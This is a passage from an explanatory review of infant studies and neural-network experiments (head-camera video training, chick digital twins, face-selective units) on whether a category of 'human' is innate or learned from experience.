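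Luca Bonatti and his colleagues answered with *The Human First Hypothesis* (2002). They agreed that ten-month-olds usually fail this test, but found that infants pass if one object looks human and the other doesn't, including when the other looks like a dog. The infants failed when both objects looked human, even if the two were obviously different. The researchers concluded that infants have information about their own species and use "human" as a basic category for deciding what counts as one thing.

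The infants could have told a doll from a toy truck without a category for humans, because only the doll looks alive and has a face. The comparison with the dog is more important because a humanlike and a doglike object both look alive and have a face. To pass that test, the infants must have used some difference between people and dogs. Quinn and Eimas's method hadn't shown infants using such a difference at three or four months.

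The evidence that "human" comes first is weaker. Pickron and Cheries (2019), in *Infants' Individuation of Faces by Gender*, note that ten-month-olds can also tell things apart by whether they are animate agents, so "human" is not the only category that works at this age. They also cite an experiment in which ten-month-olds counted two dolls if one had an upright face and the other an upside-down one. A doll with an upside-down face still represents a human, so infants may have been sorting upright human faces from everything else, which is narrower than sorting humans from other animals.

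Pickron and Cheries used real photographs and let infants search for them in a box. An experimenter took out a picture of a human face and put it back, then did the same with another picture. In one condition, the second picture was a head whose features had been replaced by shapes such as a triangle and a star. The experimenter secretly removed one of the pictures, let the infant find the other, and timed how long the infant went on reaching. Twelve-month-olds searched for 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds when there had been only one picture, so they seemed to expect another. When the two pictures showed a man and a woman, they searched for 2.1 seconds, the same as when there had been only one picture. Two-year-olds did expect a second picture after seeing a man and a woman, searching for 3.9 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds when there had been only one.

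Infants can tell men's faces from women's at three months, so the 12-month-olds did not fail because they couldn't see the difference. They seem to treat a change from one person's face to another's as less important for counting than a change from a face to something else. Because a head with a star on it is not an animal, this experiment extends the finding about faces but not the one about dogs.

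Bonatti and colleagues argue that general-purpose mechanisms can't account for their results. They may be right about the mechanisms they consider, but by ten months infants have had a lot of practice looking at people. Xu and Carey linked success in their task to learning words for objects. Infants could form a detailed category of people from experience before they have one for ducks.

### Separating the two explanations

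Since ordinary infants are surrounded by people, the most useful experiments would give a learner a great deal of experience with another species. The two explanations would then make different predictions:

| Experiment | Special route to humans or own species | Kind seen most |
|---|---|---|
| Show infants horses every day for months, then repeat Quinn and Eimas's test | Only the category of people draws in other animals | The category of horses does too |
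| Give ten-month-olds who live with a dog the counting test with a dog and a cat | They fail like other infants | They do better than other infants |
| Raise monkeys among faces of another species only | They still favour their own species | They favour the familiar species |

Sugita's monkeys come closest to the last of these, and they became tuned to whichever species' faces they saw first. But *Preference for facial averageness* (Damon, Méary and colleagues, 2017) cites nursery-reared macaques that favoured their own species despite limited experience of faces. Some monkeys reared this way had already spent time with other young macaques by the age when they showed the bias, so the bias could still come from experience. A clearer test would use monkeys that had seen only human faces.

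Pets provide a natural version of the middle experiment. *Infants' visual cognitions are influenced by household pets* (Hayward, 2016) reports that infants who grow up with pets learn to sort animals into categories earlier than those who don't. This suggests that infants form detailed categories for other animals when they see enough of them. But families with pets may differ in other ways, and sorting pictures of animals is easier than using the difference between them to count.

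Experience explains more of the evidence about when infants separate people from other animals. Newborns' preferences extend to monkeys, at least when the images are well matched, and later preferences follow the people an infant lives with. A special route could still mature after birth, and Bonatti's results with ten-month-olds are consistent with that. The results with lemur calls also suggest that infants start with something broader than "human". If experience determines the final boundary, a learner that saw mostly dogs would develop its most detailed category for dogs, and might at first treat a person as an unusual dog.

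## Neural networks trained on what a child sees

A learner that starts with no idea of people might still come to recognise them if it sees enough of them. Researchers measure how much infants see of people by fixing small cameras to hats and sending them home with families. They can also train a neural network on the recordings to test what it learns from an infant's experience.

### Faces first, then hands

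Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015), in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, collected over 100 hours of video from 22 infants aged 1 to 11 months and checked one frame every five seconds. The youngest infants had a face in view for about 15 minutes of every waking hour, and the oldest for about 5 minutes. Most of the faces an infant saw belonged to two or three people. For the youngest infants, most faces were less than two feet away, and at every age more than half showed both eyes.

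In *Why are Faces Denser in the Visual Experiences of Younger Than Older Infants?*, Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2017) tested whether older infants see fewer faces because they need less constant care and so have people in front of them less often. They counted people as well as faces in recordings from 36 infants aged 1 to 24 months. Some part of another person appeared in 39.6% of frames, and this share didn't change with age. Faces fell from 23.2% of frames for the seven youngest infants to 8.8% for the seven oldest. Among infants over 18 months, only a quarter of the frames with a person in them included a face, so roughly 30% of all their frames showed part of a person but no face.

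Much of that is hands. *From faces to hands* (Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith, 2016) follows the change in 143 hours of recordings from 34 infants. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* (Smith and Slone, 2017) reports that in over 85% of the images that show hands, the hands are touching or moving an object. These studies share most of their infants, nearly all from one county in Indiana, so they confirm one another less strongly than it might seem.

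The camera may also exaggerate the decline in faces. It covered only 41 degrees from top to bottom, so it could easily miss the face of an adult standing over a toddler. Nikolov and D'Souza (2026), in *Non‐Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years*, used a camera that covered 116 degrees to record 29 children aged 2 to 30 months playing at home. In the middle third of the picture, faces became much rarer in early infancy and slightly more common again after the first birthday. In the top third, where the older cameras would have missed many faces, they became more common and then rarer during the second year.

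Children don't necessarily look at the faces in their view. *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science* reports that in eye-tracking studies, only 2% to 12% of toddlers' visual attention goes to faces. Most of those studies lasted minutes and gave the children toys to play with, which probably lowers the figure.

Even so, an infant with no interest in people would receive a lot of data about them. Jayaraman and colleagues estimate that a three-month-old has been awake for about 800 hours and has had a face in view for about 210 of them. If faces had been as rare as they are for toddlers, the total would be about 70 hours. No other kind of object is likely to come close to 210. The faces are also large, and in early infancy they are mostly in the middle of the picture, where infants usually look. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites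 evidence that 80% of their gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the camera's image. A network that learns by predicting or matching pictures has to account for whatever fills them, and for a young infant that is often a face.

### Learning from one child's videos

Most networks of this kind have learned from SAYCam, a collection of head-camera videos from three children known as S, A and Y. The children wore the camera for an hour or two a week from the age of about six months to two and a half years.

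Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, trained a separate network on each child's videos. They cut the videos into 288-second episodes and trained the network to identify which episode a single frame came from. With 200 hours of video there would be 2,500 episodes, so guessing would almost never work. Details such as the camera angle change from second to second and don't identify an episode, but the room, the toys and the people in it usually stay the same for several minutes. To do well, the network has to learn to recognise them. Nobody has to label the frames, because the time of each frame in the recording determines its episode.

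Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, then tried newer methods on 472 hours of video: 194 from S, 141 from A and 137 from Y. The most successful method works roughly as follows:

1. Take five frames from each second of video, which gives about 3.5 million frames for S.
2. Make several altered copies of a frame by cropping it, flipping it, blurring it or changing its colours.
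3. Give different copies to two networks, a "student" and a "teacher", each of which turns its copy into a list of numbers.
4. Adjust the student so that its list is closer to the teacher's, and let the teacher slowly follow the student.
5. Repeat with other frames.

Both copies show the same scene, so the networks learn to ignore the alterations and keep what the copies share. Each trained network turns any picture into a list of numbers, called features, but has no labels for what the picture shows.

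The researchers freeze the network and train a small "linear readout" on labelled pictures to see which categories the features distinguish. The readout gives each category a score by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results. As an invented example, suppose a frame has the features 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4. If the weights for "hand" are 2, −1 and 0, its score is 1.7. If the weights for "foot" are −1, 2 and 1, its score is −0.3, so the readout chooses "hand". Such a simple readout can succeed only if the network's features already largely separate the categories.

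Orhan and Lake used nine tests, most of them with linear readouts. They compared each network with one trained in the same way on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs (the training ignored the labels). Setting the ImageNet network's result to 100 on every test, the averages were:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100 |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5 |
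| All three children | 70.2 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |
| Child S | 69.7 |
| Child A | 66.5 |
| 200 hours from adults' head cameras | 65.6 |
| Child Y | 64.5 |
| No training | 18.6 |

The scores have standard errors of about 6 to 8 points, so the differences between the children mean little. But networks trained on any child's videos scored far higher than untrained networks, and they started with no built-in knowledge of objects, animals or people.

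Some structure appeared even without a readout. When the researchers averaged the features for each ImageNet category, dogs were near other dogs, birds near birds and vehicles near vehicles. Given a picture of an elephant, the network trained on S sometimes mistakenly returned dogs, primates and other mammals as the most similar pictures, but these were still animals. This grouping is consistent with the comparison of trained networks with infants' brains, and here the training data came from a child's own surroundings.

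The networks were worse at separating things from their backgrounds. Their responses to an object often spread into the surfaces around it, and they relied more on the background than the ImageNet network did. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same problem, so Orhan and Lake suggest that a learner needs to see things against many different backgrounds.

### Were people among the categories?

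Neither paper gives a score for recognising people. For the 2020 tests, Orhan and colleagues used other researchers' notes on what child S was looking at, which contained 414 different labels after some tidying. The two most common were "mom" and "book". The team removed "mom", the category most relevant here, along with "book", because both had far more frames than the rest and a test works better when its categories are of similar size.

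Hands and feet remained among the categories, and the network could tell them apart about as well as one trained on ImageNet. When an image contained both, the network's choice usually depended on the correct parts of the image. One child's videos are therefore enough for a network to learn to distinguish two body parts, at least once a readout has been trained on labelled examples.

One task in the 2023 tests was to mark which parts of a photograph belonged to each of 21 categories, including "person", but Orhan and Lake report only the overall result across categories. ImageNet has very few categories of people, such as scuba divers and bridegrooms.

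The networks are probably good at recognising people, since people appear so often in videos of this kind. Testing this would still be worthwhile and would take little work, because the frames labelled "mom" already exist. A better test would also check whether the features place S's mother in the same group as strangers, and keep both apart from the family cat. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that people have a special status in the network, because a readout can find a carseat in the same way.

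### The larger BabyView recordings

For *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) recorded 868 hours of sharper video from 31 families. Their camera had a taller view, so an adult's face and the toys in a child's hands could both fit in the picture. They hoped better and more varied recordings would produce better networks.

Adding more video from children's head cameras didn't improve object recognition. A network trained on ImageNet put 77.6% of new ImageNet photographs in the right one of 1,000 categories. A network trained on SAYCam and half of BabyView scored 53.3%, and adding the other half of BabyView left the score unchanged. Long and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that their method would need more than 10 million hours of such video, or over 2,000 years of waking life, to match the ImageNet network. That estimate can't be taken literally because it extrapolates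 from less than 1,500 hours, but the method had clearly almost stopped improving.

The two groups got similar results but drew different conclusions. A score of 53.3% is 69% of 77.6%, almost exactly the fraction Orhan and Lake found. Orhan and Lake call this respectable because they are asking whether a learner can form categories without specialised knowledge. Long and colleagues, who are asking whether it learns as efficiently as a child, call it a "data gap". Their question matters more to the claim that people are an easy category to learn. But ImageNet is a harsh test of efficiency, since toddlers can't sort 1,000 kinds of thing either, and a network may learn about the people who appear in so many of its frames long before it can tell dog breeds apart.

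A different learning task closes part of the gap. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on pairs of BabyView frames less than half a second apart. The network received all of the first frame but only 10% of the second, in scattered patches, and had to predict the rest. The first frame already showed what things looked like, so the patches mainly provided information about what had moved.

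To find an object with this network, without using labels, the researchers pretend to move a small piece of the object and see what else the network predicts will move. If they shift a patch on a cup's handle, the network should predict that the rest of the cup will move and the table will stay still. The network followed movement and separated objects almost as well as specialised systems trained with human labels, and it judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy. It did about as well on most of these tasks when trained on only 132 hours of one child's video.

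The network performed much worse when Aw and colleagues hid patches equally in both frames. The task that hides them unequally includes nothing specific to cups or people, but it is a powerful prior because it pushes the network to treat movement separately from appearance. Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism", meaning that the way of learning and the procedures for using what has been learned are innate, while the content comes from experience. They leave open how a learner gets from moving objects to named kinds of thing, so their network doesn't show whether "person" would be one of those kinds.

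Other groups are adding sound. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) provides networks trained on pictures and language from BabyView, though it describes the robustness of word learning from such recordings as an open question.

### The child behind the camera

The training video may reflect an innate bias towards people, even though the networks had none built in. A head-mounted camera records what the child turns towards, so if infants have an innate bias to turn towards faces, the video will contain more faces and the network will benefit from the child's bias. Orhan and Lake acknowledge that the child has already structured the video to some extent.

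Carers also shape what infants see. Infants under three months can't easily turn their heads or change position to bring a face into view, so somebody has to put it there. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given infants a preference for faces and adults an urge to put their faces in front of infants, with each rewarding the other by responding. If that is right, evolution could supply an infant with 200 hours of close-up faces without building much into the infant's brain.

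This objection is hard to answer with the existing recordings, but it doesn't seem to undermine the general result. The network trained on adults' head cameras scored about as well as those trained on the children's, and the one trained on YouTube clips scored slightly higher, so the features don't depend on a child choosing the view. But adults also turn towards people, and YouTube clips mostly show people doing things, so human interests shaped the views that all of these networks learned from.

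The exact direction of gaze may matter as well. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) used recordings of 38 toddlers playing with their carers. The researchers cropped the video around the point where each toddler was looking and compared networks trained on these crops with networks trained on random crops or without eye movements. The toddlers' gaze helped the networks learn about objects. The study was about toys, but a child's gaze at faces would presumably help a network learn about faces in the same way.

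The objection is weaker for SAYCam than it would be for recordings from birth, because filming began at about six months. These networks therefore missed the period when faces are most common and when newborns' face bias should most affect what infants see. By the second year, the footage showed more hands than faces.

A direct test would be to remove frames with people until people are as rare as, say, cats, and see how well the network still recognises them. Researchers could also train a network on video from a camera fixed to a pram. The video would still show carers leaning in, but it wouldn't reflect the child's choice to look at them.

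### Learning hands from things that move other things

If evolution did have to give infants a prior, it might have been very small. Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman argued this in 2012 in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, using a program that learned from ordinary videos to recognise hands and then to judge where people were looking.

Hands are hard to learn from appearance alone because they are small and change shape constantly. A fist looks little like an open palm. Ullman and his colleagues describe hands as statistically inconspicuous, meaning that a system searching for common visual patterns would not tend to pick them out. Ullman's team gave the program one cue, a "mover" event, in which something already moving reaches something still and the still thing then moves or changes, as when a hand picks up a cup. The program could detect this from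 movement in small areas of the image, without recognising either the hand or the cup.

The learning then went in stages:

1. The program collects pictures of whatever did the moving. In videos of people handling things, these are mostly hands.
2. It uses the pictures as examples to learn what a hand looks like when it is grasping.
3. It follows the hand before and after the event, which gives it examples of other shapes and positions.
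4. It learns where hands usually are in relation to the rest of the body, so it can find one even when its shape is unfamiliar.
5. It uses the same events to learn about gaze. People usually look at an object as they take hold of it, so the direction from the face to the event is probably the direction in which the person is looking. After enough examples, the program can estimate this direction from the face alone.

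Mover events provided the training signal, without any labels for hands or gaze direction. They worked better than the other cues the researchers tried.

The cue is no more complicated than the three-blob template for faces, and it contains nothing about fingers, skin, bodies or people. Yet it leads to a social skill, working out what another person is attending to. It also suits what infants see, because the hands in their view are often handling something.

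To learn about gaze, the system needs more than the cue. It also needs the location of the face and the assumption that people look at what they grasp. Infants would need these too, and might get them from a face bias and from experience. The program shows that such a prior would be enough, but not that infants have it or need it to learn about hands.

Networks trained on BabyView suggest that a learner might discover without being taught that hands move objects. Aw and colleagues tested their network on clips of a hand pushing, lifting or separating objects. While the network predicted where an object would go, several of its attention heads (components that select which parts of the image to use) consistently followed the hand, although the network was not given the rule that hands cause movement. However, a hand caused the movement in every clip, and the researchers supplied the hand's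 new position. The same attention heads might follow a stick or a rolling ball just as closely. Replacing the hand with a stick would show whether the network had learned something about hands or only about things that move other objects.

Ullman's cue has the same limit, since it leads to people only if people are the main things that move other objects. It picks out hands in a home because hands move most of the objects there. In a factory it would pick out robot arms, and in a kennel it would pick out paws and noses.

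### Chicks and their digital twins

Head cameras can't record everything an infant has seen. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University avoids this problem by raising newly hatched chicks in boxes where screens show them a single computer-generated object. In one set of experiments, the object turned through only a small range of angles. The chicks imprinted on it and later recognised it from angles they had never seen.

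To make a "digital twin" of such an experiment, the researchers rebuild the box in a video-game engine, move a simulated chick around inside it, and train a network on what the simulated chick sees. The network then has much the same visual experience as the real chick, and a real chick's preferences don't decide where the simulated one looks.

*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, by Donsuk Lee, Pranav Gujarathi and Wood (2021), reported that the networks recognised an object from new angles as well as the chicks did. The laboratory later got the same result with vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images. These learned by treating views close together in time as views of the same thing. Seeing one object in one box was enough for both the networks and the chicks, although people often describe neural networks as needing far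 more data than animals do.

The comparison slightly favours the networks, because the researchers used a classifier trained on labelled views to read out the networks' answers. A chick gets no labels and shows that it recognises the object by walking to it.

For a 2024 study, the laboratory raised chicks with one object on one background and then showed them the object on new backgrounds. All the chicks still recognised it. The researchers then put several kinds of network in control of artificial chicks, which lived in a virtual copy of the box and had to choose where to go. None of the networks recognised the object on a new background, because they had learned the object and its original background together.

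This is a more extreme version of the weakness that Orhan and Lake found. Real chicks seem to start with something these networks lacked, a way of separating an object from its background, perhaps by grouping things that move together. The failure may matter less for learning about people, since a learner that saw its mother in only one room might have trouble recognising her in another, but an infant sees her in many.

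The chick studies used objects that didn't look like animals, so they can't show whether a network would develop a chick's preference for living movement. Training a network only to recognise things also wouldn't make it prefer any of them. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (2024), from the same laboratory, explores where a preference might come from. Its artificial fish learned by trial and error and received rewards for curiosity. Raised in groups in virtual tanks, they began to swim together and preferred members of their own group to other fish.

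Nobody had built in an interest in other fish. It probably arose because the other fish were the most interesting things to watch in an otherwise dull tank. That would give companions special weight without a detector for them, but only while the tank held nothing more interesting.

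## Face-selective units in networks never taught about faces

An artificial fish can show a preference by swimming towards something, but a network that only processes pictures cannot, so researchers look inside it for units (artificial neurons) that respond more strongly to one kind of picture than to others. Monkeys and humans have face-selective neurons, and a network is convenient for studying where such selectivity comes from because its builders know its initial state and can check every picture it was given.

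### The YouTube network

Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford (2011) reported an early and influential result in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on unlabelled frames, one from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. The network learned to turn each frame into a set of features from which it could rebuild the frame, with a penalty for using many features at once.

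A standard face-detection program found faces in under 3% of the small patches sampled from the frames. The share of whole frames with a face was probably higher, since each frame had about eleven times the area of a patch.

The team then tested every unit on 37,000 new pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds, counted any response above the threshold as "face", and kept the threshold that gave the most correct answers. They did the same for human bodies and cats' faces, with these results:

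| Share of correct answers | Faces | Human bodies | Cats' faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Best unit before training | 67% | 67% | 66% |
| Best simple filter | 74% | 68% | 68% |
| Best unit after training | 82% | 77% | 75% |

The "simple filter" is a patch cut from a training picture and compared directly with each test picture. The researchers tried 100,000 of these patches and kept the best.

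Choosing the best of many units inflates the score, but the untrained network's best unit was chosen the same way and barely beat always answering "no". The trained unit also kept responding when faces changed size or turned to the side. It depended on having seen faces. When the team removed the training frames in which the program had found a face, the best unit's score fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below the simple filter's.

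Le and colleagues suggested that a baby could, in principle, learn to group faces into one class just by seeing many of them, without guidance or rewards. Their result supports this, but it is little evidence that people are easier to learn than cats. Faces had the highest score, but the simple filter also scored highest on faces. Training improved on the filter's score by about 8 percentage points for faces, 9 for bodies and 7 for cats.

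### Face units before any training

Ten years later, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, reported face-selective units in networks that had not been trained. They used AlexNet, the image-recognition network that O'Doherty's team compared with infants' brains, and set its connection strengths at random. This result is consistent with the untrained YouTube network's poor score, because the earlier test required a unit to sort individual pictures correctly, while this one required only a reliably higher average response to faces.

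The researchers showed each network 200 pictures from each of several classes, including faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for properties such as brightness, contrast and size. They called a unit face-selective if it responded more to faces than to every non-face class (*p* < 0.001). About 250 of the 43,264 units in the last feature-extraction layer met this criterion. If no unit distinguished the classes, about 22 would pass by chance when comparing faces with just one other class, and fewer would pass when comparing faces with every class.

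To measure how strongly a unit preferred faces, they calculated

selectivity = (mean response to faces − mean response to other things) / *s*,

where *s* is the typical spread of the responses (the square root of the average of the two variances). For example, a unit that averages 1.2 for faces and 0.7 for other things, with a spread of 0.5, scores 1. The face units' average score was comparable to that of face-selective neurons in monkeys.

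The units might have been responding to skin texture or to a single feature such as an eye. The team tested this with scrambled faces, made by shuffling small patches of the picture, and with "texforms", which keep a face's texture but destroy its overall shape. The units responded much less to both than to whole faces, and no more to them than to other objects. They also responded less to upside-down faces, but this is limited evidence of a face template because the researchers had chosen the units for their response to upright faces, and almost any change to the pictures would tend to reduce that response.

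To test detection, Baek and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's responses to 40 faces and 40 other pictures, then tried it on new ones. In one network, the 465 face-selective units let the classifier find faces nearly as well as all 43,264 units did. Units selective for other objects also let it detect faces, but units with no preference did not. The classifier had learned from labelled faces, so the random network supplied responses that a learner could use to detect faces but didn't detect them by itself.

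### Is a random preference innate?

This selectivity is innate in the narrow sense that the network can't have learned it from faces. But besides its 465 face units, the network had 772 units selective for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. Baek and colleagues tested the 1,000 categories of ImageNet and found selective units for 39, including the gazania, a kind of daisy. Categories whose pictures produced similar responses in the network tended to have more selective units (*r* = 0.59).

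The random network therefore contains no information about people. It combines the features of a picture in thousands of arbitrary ways, and some of these combinations happen to respond more strongly to faces, which are fairly simple and similar to one another. Such wiring could explain how a newborn's brain can tell faces from other things, but not why newborns prefer to look at faces, because it would give an infant no more reason to turn towards a face than towards a horn.

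Later work also casts doubt on how far the selectivity in untrained networks extends. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, found category-selective units in an untrained AlexNet, but the units' preferences did not carry over to a second set of pictures. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, found the same with a newer type of network. Baek's units kept their preference when tested on new faces, including three sets from other sources. The results may differ because the later teams also changed the comparison objects, which is a harder test, since a unit that prefers faces to chairs and horns may not prefer them to everything else.

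Training could strengthen or weaken the preference for faces that arose from random weights. The face units became more selective when Baek and colleagues added a labelled category of faces to the training pictures, and less selective when they left out classes that showed faces. Selectivity also fell after training on ordinary ImageNet, which includes many faces but has no category for them, apparently because classifying its pictures depends little on detecting faces.

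### Training without faces

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, ran a version of the face-deprivation experiment on AlexNet. They screened ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures with a face detector, then had two people check what was left and removed any picture that either person thought showed the face of a human or another primate, including cartoons. They also dropped categories with too few pictures left, then trained the network to name objects using the remaining 662,619 pictures in 736 categories.

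To test the network, they froze its feature layers and trained new classifiers on top, using labelled faces:

| | Face-deprived network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising that a picture shows a face | 86.5% | 93.9% |
| Telling 133 people apart | 69.3% | 65.9% |
| Face-selective channels | 2 | 4 |
| Average response to faces, relative to the next-best category | 1.29 | 3.63 |

The deprived network did slightly worse at recognising faces as faces and slightly better at telling people apart. Xu and colleagues explain both results by how the networks grouped the pictures. The deprived network represented faces as less similar to one another and less distinct from objects such as bowling pins. Its face channels (a channel is a set of units that detect the same feature in different parts of the picture) also responded about equally to upright and upside-down faces, whereas those of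 the ordinary network responded more strongly to upright ones.

They conclude that a "face module" can emerge without experience of faces. The classification results do show that features learned from other things are useful for faces, but "module" seems too strong a word for two weakly selective channels. The layer had 256 channels and the test used 205 categories. Each channel must respond most to some category, so the average category would draw the strongest response from 1.25 channels even if none of the channels were special. Five more deprived networks produced one or two face channels each. The researchers did require the stronger response to faces to be statistically reliable, and not every channel's top category would pass that test, but one or two channels is still about what one might expect for an ordinary category.

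The network still saw some faces, because the screening covered only humans, other primates and humanlike figures, so pictures of dogs and cats could stay. A dog has two eyes above a nose and mouth, and training on ImageNet involves distinguishing many breeds of dog, which is good training for distinguishing people. Removing every animal with a face would be a much stricter test.

Arcaro's monkeys, by contrast, had no stable face patches after a year without faces, although their hand regions developed. The two results are compatible, because a brain scan detects a patch only if many face-selective neurons lie close together, and the equivalent of two weakly selective channels out of 256 might not show up. The network also had hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures to learn from, and the researchers then taught its classifiers about faces.

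### Why face units sit together

Units in an ordinary network have no positions corresponding to places on the cortex, so even a highly selective network doesn't explain why the brain has face regions. One explanation is that brains have to keep most connections short, which favours placing neurons that work together near one another. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2025) calculate in *Retinotopic scaffolding of high-level vision* that if each of 100 billion neurons connected directly to all the others, the wiring would fill a ball with a radius of about 8.6 kilometres.

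The same researchers had already tested whether this pressure produces face regions. In *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex* (Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut, 2022), they arranged units on square grids and trained the network to make few recognition errors while keeping its wiring cost low. The cost of each connection was

cost = *D*² × *W*² / (1 + *W*²),

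where *D* is its length and *W* its strength. A connection of strength 1 costs 0.005 if its length is 0.1 and 0.02 if its length is 0.2, so doubling the length quadruples the cost.

This pressure alone did not produce much clustering. Clear clusters for faces, objects and scenes appeared when the researchers added a restriction found in real brains, where long connections between areas mostly excite other neurons. But faces supplied a third of the training categories, and the network had to learn to name 100 individual people. The model therefore explains why face units gather in one place once a system needs to recognise faces, but not why a system would come to need this.

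In their 2025 model of where the clusters form, Blauch and colleagues connected the grids to a map of the visual field and showed the network faces and objects at smaller sizes than scenes, roughly as people see them. Each time they trained the network from a new random start, face and scene regions formed at opposite ends of the grid. Without the link to the visual map, clusters still formed but their positions varied. This supports Arcaro's proposal that face patches develop from a map of the visual field, although the modellers chose the viewing sizes.

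Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, produced clusters without a face-specific task or a wiring cost. They mapped the features of an AlexNet trained to name ImageNet's objects onto a 20-by-20 grid of units, so that neighbouring units responded to similar things. The grid divided into zones that responded more to animals or to inanimate objects, and a face cluster appeared within the animal zone, as in the human brain. Unlike the brain, the grid also had a clear cluster for cars and none for bodies. The animal zone also responded to texforms of animals that people can't recognise, so it seems to depend more on texture and rough shape than on anything about being alive.

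*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) used a newer model's responses to predict which kinds of video would activate separate brain networks in people. Brain scans confirmed three of these predictions, for faces, animals and natural landscapes.

### Learning to tell pictures apart

Contrastive training, the self-supervised method used for one of the networks in O'Doherty's comparison, better explains why a network would develop face units. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* reported that such training groups pictures by category without any labels. The network is trained only to tell pictures apart, but pictures of the same kind of thing share many features, so it represents them similarly.

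Prince and colleagues used a closely related method to look for selective units in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They found separate units for faces, bodies, scenes and written words, and these preferences did carry over to new pictures. They then tested what the units contributed by "lesioning" them, or setting their output to zero. First they trained a readout to name ImageNet's 1,000 categories, counting an answer as correct if the right category was among its five best guesses. Then they silenced all the face units and measured how accuracy changed for each category.

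The damage was greatest for several breeds of dog and for things often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Accuracy on the ten worst-affected categories fell by an average of 53 percentage points. Silencing the scene units instead barely affected those ten categories, and silencing the same number of randomly chosen units did not selectively harm particular categories. The face units therefore had a specific function in the network, but much of that function was recognising dogs. ImageNet has no category for faces, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the lesions harmed face recognition itself.

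Janini and Cichy compared the face units in eight self-supervised networks with the fusiform face area of 32 people, using 40 types of picture. The types that strongly activated the brain region tended to activate the units too, with an average correlation of 0.73. The units also responded more to animals' faces, and to objects that happen to look like faces, than to ordinary objects. They responded more to cartoon faces than to objects in only one of the eight networks, and in four they responded more to the objects. Results for pictures of eyes were also mixed.

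These networks had no built-in preference for faces and were trained without labels, so general learning from pictures is enough to produce units that resemble a human face region in many ways. The brain may develop its face region differently, and the training pictures reflect what people choose to photograph, much as the child's-eye videos reflect where children turn. The networks' category also differs from "human" because it includes dogs and face-like objects but mostly excludes cartoon faces, which any person would recognise as faces.

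### Available or privileged?

A unit that separates faces from objects shows that some later process could use the category, but not that faces have a special status among the network's categories. A random network has face units but makes no use of them. The YouTube network's cat unit improved on a simple filter by almost as much as its face unit did. Even the contrastive networks, whose face units do matter to recognition, have comparable units for scenes and words.

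Counting face units can't show whether a network treats faces specially, because it will need more units for a common or varied category even if it treats all categories alike. A fair test needs a comparison category that appears as often as faces, at similar sizes and with as much variety. Researchers could create one by digitally replacing every head in the training pictures with a vase, giving each person their own vase. If a network trained on the edited pictures developed as many vase units as a network trained on the originals developed face units, the face units would reflect the training pictures rather than any special treatment of faces.

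The next step would be to silence the units and measure how much worse the network performs the task it was trained on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that silencing a network's face units raises its error by 8% and silencing its car units raises it by 2%. If faces appear in 20% of the pictures and cars in 5%, the damage is proportional to how common each category is, so it isn't evidence that faces have a special status. If faces and cars were equally common, the same increases would mean that the network depends on faces more than their frequency explains.

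Causal tests like this can reveal differences that measures of selectivity miss. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026), training that favoured placing similar units close together raised the average score on a causal test of a category's most active units from 1.68 to 2.79. As the title indicates, individual units did not become more specialised in a single concept.

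Silencing units tests only how much a network relies on a category. Infants also give faces extra attention, and most of these networks can't choose what to look at. Testing for this extra attention requires a system that controls its own camera and has another task. For example, researchers could reward it for watching a dial and measure how much reward it gives up to look at a face, compared with a vase that moves just as unpredictably. If it gives up the same amount for both, unpredictable movement is what draws its attention. If it consistently gives up more for the face, even when faces have never brought it any reward, it is privileging faces much as a newborn does.

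## What follows for learning systems without evolved priors

Newborns probably have some unlearned help in turning towards faces, so their success can't directly show what a system without that help would do. John Wentworth's argument for shared categories may avoid this problem, because it starts from how children learn words and doesn't depend on what newborns can do. It applies to every category that people have a word for.

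### Learning a word from one example

Children often learn roughly what a new word means from a few examples, sometimes from one. Wentworth's calculation about the word "apple" showed that they can't be choosing among all possible ways of sorting images. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) conclude in *Natural Latents* that children must already have done nearly all the work of finding things a word could refer to when they first hear it.

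*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024) describes learning in two stages. A child first groups similar experiences into clusters, without needing words, and then attaches words to the clusters. The second stage is easy because choosing one cluster out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information (2^10 is 1,024), and a single clear example can supply that much by showing which cluster the word belongs to.

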